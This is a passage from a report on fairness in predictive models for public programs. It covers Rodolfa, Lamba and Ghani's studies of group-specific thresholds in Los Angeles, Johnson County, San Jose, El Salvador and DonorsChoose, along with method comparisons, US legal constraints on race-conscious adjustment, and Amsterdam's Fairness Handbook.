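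There is less evidence from sources other than interviews about how people use fairness tools. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) reports no earlier research on how the use and maintenance of open-source fairness tools vary. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (2025) compares the tools' features but leaves interviews about why practitioners choose one tool over another to future work.

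### The course since 2020

The 2020 class had two course numbers, and Carnegie Mellon now offers two courses. In *Teaching*, Ghani lists both the Policy Lab and Machine Learning in Practice among the courses he typically teaches. The Data Science for Social Good group (DSSG) was still updating the Policy Lab's public code repository in October 2025.

Machine Learning in Practice has changed more, and its later syllabuses are not evidence of what Rodolfa taught. In fall 2023, Ghani taught it alone and gave fairness one of three modules (Ghani, 2023). Each team tried three ways of reducing bias in its own project: changing the training data, for instance by resampling it; changing how the model learned; and adjusting the model's output afterwards, as group-specific thresholds do. The write-up of the results was worth 15% of the grade.

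By the fall of 2025, Ghani had reduced fairness to one introductory session. Teams still produced a write-up worth 15%, but they could choose interpretability or uncertainty as the topic instead of fairness. Teams that chose fairness had to say who would be affected, which methods they had tried and whether the results would help DonorsChoose, its teachers or their students.

William Cohen taught the spring 2026 version. In *10-718 ML in Practice*, Cohen (2026) promised to emphasize ethics and fairness throughout. A project counted for 60% of the grade and discussion for 40%. Students could not use a standard research dataset. *Big Data and Social Science* was one of the two general references he recommended.

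## Testing the argument on real public programs

Rodolfa and his co-authors argue that an agency with few places to give can usually make its choices fairer without making them much less accurate. This depends on designing the models with equity in mind, because the models the researchers built for accuracy alone left large gaps between groups.

### Ways to act on a gap

In their chapter for Routledge, Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani suggest presenting candidate models as a menu, so that officials can see what they would give up for each gain in fairness. Their hypothetical example measures fairness by the ratio of two groups' false discovery rates, where 1 means parity. The last column below applies it to a program with 100 places.

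| False discovery ratio | Precision | Correct selections |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 1.2 | 0.73 | 73 |
| 1.1 | 0.70 | 70 |
| 1.0 | 0.64 | 64 |

The first step reduces correct selections by two and the last by six, so an agency might reasonably stop at 1.1. If there are more than two groups, the agency also has to decide whether to judge a model by its average gap or its largest.

A team can also keep one model and change how it turns scores into places. One way is to set a different threshold for each group. If the budget is flexible, this doesn't have to take places from anyone, because the agency can keep everyone on the original list and add people from under-represented groups. The method works best with recall, which never falls as an agency goes further down a list. As a result, apart from ties, only one division of a given number of places between groups balances recall.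 The false discovery rate is harder to balance because it can rise or fall as the list gets longer.

Another option is a partial lottery. In one project with 150 places, Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani found large gaps in false discovery rates by age and race among the 150 people with the highest scores. The gaps were smaller among the top 1,000, and precision was only a little lower, so they suggested drawing the 150 at random from those 1,000. Everyone in the draw, including the person ranked first, would have a 15% chance of a place, which staff might find hard to defend. A single draw could also be uneven. A group with 200 of the 1,000 names would get 30 places on average but could easily get 25 or 35. But because 850 people would miss out by chance, the agency would learn what happens without the help.

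### The Los Angeles case study

The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office intended to use social service plans in place of ordinary sentencing. Its Recidivism Reduction and Drug Diversion unit wanted to prepare the plans in advance because it had little time to write one between a booking and the end of a case, and some of the records were on paper.

The office supplied records from 1995 to 2017. No single number identified each person, so Rodolfa and colleagues matched names, birth dates, addresses and license numbers, which linked 2,456,365 cases to 1,531,534 people. They tested many models at six-month intervals and chose one that was both accurate and stable. They also made predictions for the second half of 2017 before they had its records, and precision was 69%, compared with 73% in the first half.

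A plan takes effect only if the person comes back with a new case, so preparing one for somebody who doesn't return wastes staff time but does that person little harm. The researchers therefore focused on people the model missed and compared recall. Recall was similar for Black and white people but considerably lower for Hispanic people.

To set the thresholds, they ranked the people in each group by score and calculated the group's recall at every position on its list. They then merged the lists in order of recall and took the first 150 people. If group A has 200 people in need and group B has 100, each correct selection adds half a percentage point to A's recall and a full point to B's, so the merged list has about two correct selections from A for every one from B. The number of people selected from each group then determines how the agency divides its next list.

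With 150 places, equal recall lowered precision from 72.7% to 70.7%, or from 109 correct selections to about 106. Setting recall in proportion to prevalence lowered precision by the same amount. To meet either goal without dropping anyone, the unit would have had to prepare roughly 50% more plans, 218 for equal recall or 228 for the proportional rule.

Equal recall and the proportional rule both gave many more places to Hispanic people. But equal recall gave Black people fewer places than the unadjusted list did. The proportional rule kept their number about the same, because Black people in the data returned at a higher rate. A city that wanted to help both groups would need to know this before choosing a rule.

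The comparison appears to use the same six months to set the thresholds and to measure their drawbacks, which tends to make a method look better than it is. When the case study was published, the office was still exploring how to use the model in its daily work, so nobody yet knew whether the plans helped.

### Four programs, tested on later records

In their 2021 *Nature Machine Intelligence* study, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani set thresholds on data from one period and tested them on data from a later one. They used the four settings below.

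| Setting | Outcome the model predicts | Prevalence | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 | Race and ethnicity |
| San Jose, California | Housing violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Neighborhoods with median income above or below $55,000 |
| El Salvador | Student doesn't return next school year | 25% | 10,000 | Students well above the usual age for their grade, and others |
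| DonorsChoose | Project not fully funded within four months | 24% | 1,000 | Schools with higher or lower poverty |

They first trained a range of models on past cases, then used the next period to select one and decide how many places each group should get. Then they retrained the model and applied those numbers to a third period, whose outcomes had played no part in the decisions. They repeated this over five to ten test periods in each setting. Because they carried forward the number of places for each group rather than the score cutoffs, the total stayed fixed even if scores drifted.

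Before the adjustment, recall in Johnson County was 40% to 100% higher for white residents than for Black residents, depending on the period. Afterwards it was close to equal. El Salvador had the largest initial gap, at up to 250%. The adjustment substantially reduced the gaps in all four settings, and average precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting. In an early test on a single period in Johnson County, the adjustment lowered precision by an average of 0.06 percentage points across all the candidate models.

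None of the changes in precision was statistically significant, but with as few as five test periods the researchers could have missed a small loss. The size of the changes is more convincing than the significance tests. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani also varied the number of places in Johnson County and found almost no loss of precision at any number they tried.

The results were less steady for Hispanic residents, who made up about 11% of the people in the Johnson County data. Choosing the best model separately for each group made matters worse for them. The researchers think this happened because a model can look best largely by chance when it is tested on so few people.

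All these results come from past records. San Jose checked its model in a four-month field trial in 2017, but the researchers report only that the trial confirmed the model's accuracy.

### Why the cost can be small

Suppose a program has 500 places and 300 of them go to people in need, a precision of 60%. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people in need, and the program reaches 169 in group A and 131 in group B. The agency takes 40 places from people in group A near the cutoff, who each have a 0.50 chance of being in need. It gives those places to the next 40 people in group B, who each have a 0.45 chance.

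Group A loses 20 expected correct selections and group B gains 18, which leaves 149 in each. Recall was 16.9% in A and 13.1% in B, and it is now 14.9% in both. The program has lost two expected correct selections out of 300, so precision falls from 60% to 59.6%. In general,

loss in precision = share of places that change hands × difference in the chance of need

Here that is 40/500 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points.

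Precision would fall much further if the model were poor at identifying need in group B. If the next people on B's list had only a 0.10 chance of being in need, each exchange would lower precision more and narrow the recall gap less. The agency would have to move about 63 places to equalize recall, and precision would fall to about 55%.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani hypothesize a similar explanation for their results. When places are scarce, they suggest, the cutoff falls high on the list, and many people just below it are also in need. They expect fairness to reduce accuracy more in programs with enough places to go far down the list, where each extra place adds little recall, and in programs whose data predict need much less well for one group.

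### Choosing a fairer model or adjusting a good one

In the chapter's example, reaching parity means a loss of 11 percentage points, much more than in these results. The example's numbers are invented, and it uses the false discovery rate rather than recall. It also reaches parity by switching to a different model, which can reorder the whole list, whereas group-specific thresholds change only who is selected near the cutoff.

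Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani tested that kind of switch in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, using the same four settings. For DonorsChoose, choosing a fairer model could remove the gap but lowered precision by nearly half. In Johnson County, one group's recall was still 1.27 times the other's on average, even after a large loss of precision. In San Jose, switching models didn't reduce the gap at all. The steep tradeoff between fairness and precision is therefore realistic for a team that relies on model selection alone.

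They also compared several other methods:

| Method | Result across the four settings |
|---|---|
| Remove the group attribute from the data | Some improvement for DonorsChoose and El Salvador, no effect in San Jose, slightly worse in Johnson County |
| Resample the training data | Some versions helped for DonorsChoose and El Salvador, but none produced fair results in the other two |
| Add a fairness constraint during training | Slight improvement in three settings, clearly worse in El Salvador |
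| Choose a separate model for each group, with group-specific thresholds | Gaps consistently smaller, but no clear gain in precision over a single model |
| Use one model with group-specific thresholds | Gaps removed in most settings and reduced in all, at negligible cost in precision |

The training constraint did poorly because it balances errors around the model's default cutoff, but the agency selects only the top k people, and the balance may not hold at that cutoff. Group-specific thresholds also had an advantage because they equalize recall directly, and recall was the measure of success. The comparison is good evidence for small programs that aim for equal recall, but it doesn't show which method would work best for other goals.

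### People who lose their places

Under a fixed budget, using group-specific thresholds excludes some people who would have been selected on their score alone. Critics call this unfair because it treats people with similar risk differently. Rodolfa and colleagues reply that an agency makes the same tradeoff whenever it picks a fairer but less accurate model. That choice also excludes some people who would have qualified under the more accurate model, but they are harder to identify.

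This reply shows that the tradeoff is hard to avoid, but doesn't give the person turned away a reason to accept it. A better reply is that scores near the cutoff are imprecise. In Los Angeles, precision fell more between the first and second halves of 2017 than it did when the researchers equalized recall. When the model's accuracy varies that much, someone with a slightly higher score has only a weak claim to a place. If the differences in score are large, the objection is much harder to answer, and expanding the program may be the only option that both sides accept.

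### US law on the use of race

The legal discussion in the case study centers on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court decision against a city that had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the scores. Some legal scholars think the Court's reasoning might forbid an agency from adjusting an algorithm along racial lines after seeing its results. Others argue that the harm in *Ricci* was taking back a benefit people had already earned, so an agency may still correct a model it will use for future decisions.

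That answer is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2020. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against neutral policies with unequal effects, which reduced the federal pressure to close such gaps. A city that sets a lower cutoff for one race classifies people by race, which courts allow only if it passes a very demanding test. The admissions ruling doesn't settle how courts would treat a list for social services, but an agency can't safely assume that the thresholds proposed for Los Angeles would be lawful.

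The problem is smaller for other attributes. San Jose's groups were based on neighborhood income and DonorsChoose's on school poverty, and US courts examine such distinctions much less strictly. A random draw from a longer list also avoids using anyone's race to decide who gets a place, but it may not equalize recall.

### Labels and outcomes

Label bias can hide a disparity even when measured recall is equal. In Los Angeles, the label is a new case or booking. Rodolfa and colleagues accept that this is a poor measure of crime but argue that it suits the program, since staff use a plan only when someone has a new case. That defense is convincing for Los Angeles but doesn't apply in Johnson County, where a jail booking partly stands in for a need for mental health care. Residents whose illness never leads to a booking don't count as people in need, so recall there doesn't measure whether the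 program reaches them fairly.

Application bias can also undo a fair selection, for instance if caseworkers follow the model's list for some people and override it for others. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani give two examples: after-school tutoring that students with jobs or family duties may be unable to attend, and programs that work poorly for people whose first language isn't English. Being on a list of likely offenders could also carry a stigma. The Los Angeles design reduces that risk because staff don't contact people or tell them they are on the list.

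Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani accept the general point. They describe fairness in predictions as a stand-in for fairness in people's lives, and they doubt that fair decisions are usually the largest part of achieving fairness in people's lives. The case study and the two 2021 papers don't measure whether the help narrowed any gap in returns to jail, dropout or housing safety.

### Amsterdam's use of the fairness tree

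The fairness tree also appears in the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which credits it to Saleiro and his Aequitas co-authors, including Rodolfa and Ghani. The handbook cites the textbook chapter on how to choose a definition of fairness.

The handbook is less cautious about data than the chapter is. Its version of the tree includes a question about whether a team trusts its labels, but according to the accompanying text, staff can trust the labels in most datasets. This advice is risky for fraud detection, one of the handbook's main examples, because an agency finds fraud only in the cases it investigates.

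The handbook also gives the wrong formula for equalized odds, a standard that requires groups to have the same recall and the same false positive rate. The formula divides the number of true positives by the number of people the model selects, which gives precision. A team that used it to audit a fraud model could approve one that wrongly flags innocent people in one group far more often than in another. COMPAS had similar precision for Black and white defendants, but its false positive rates for the two groups were far apart.
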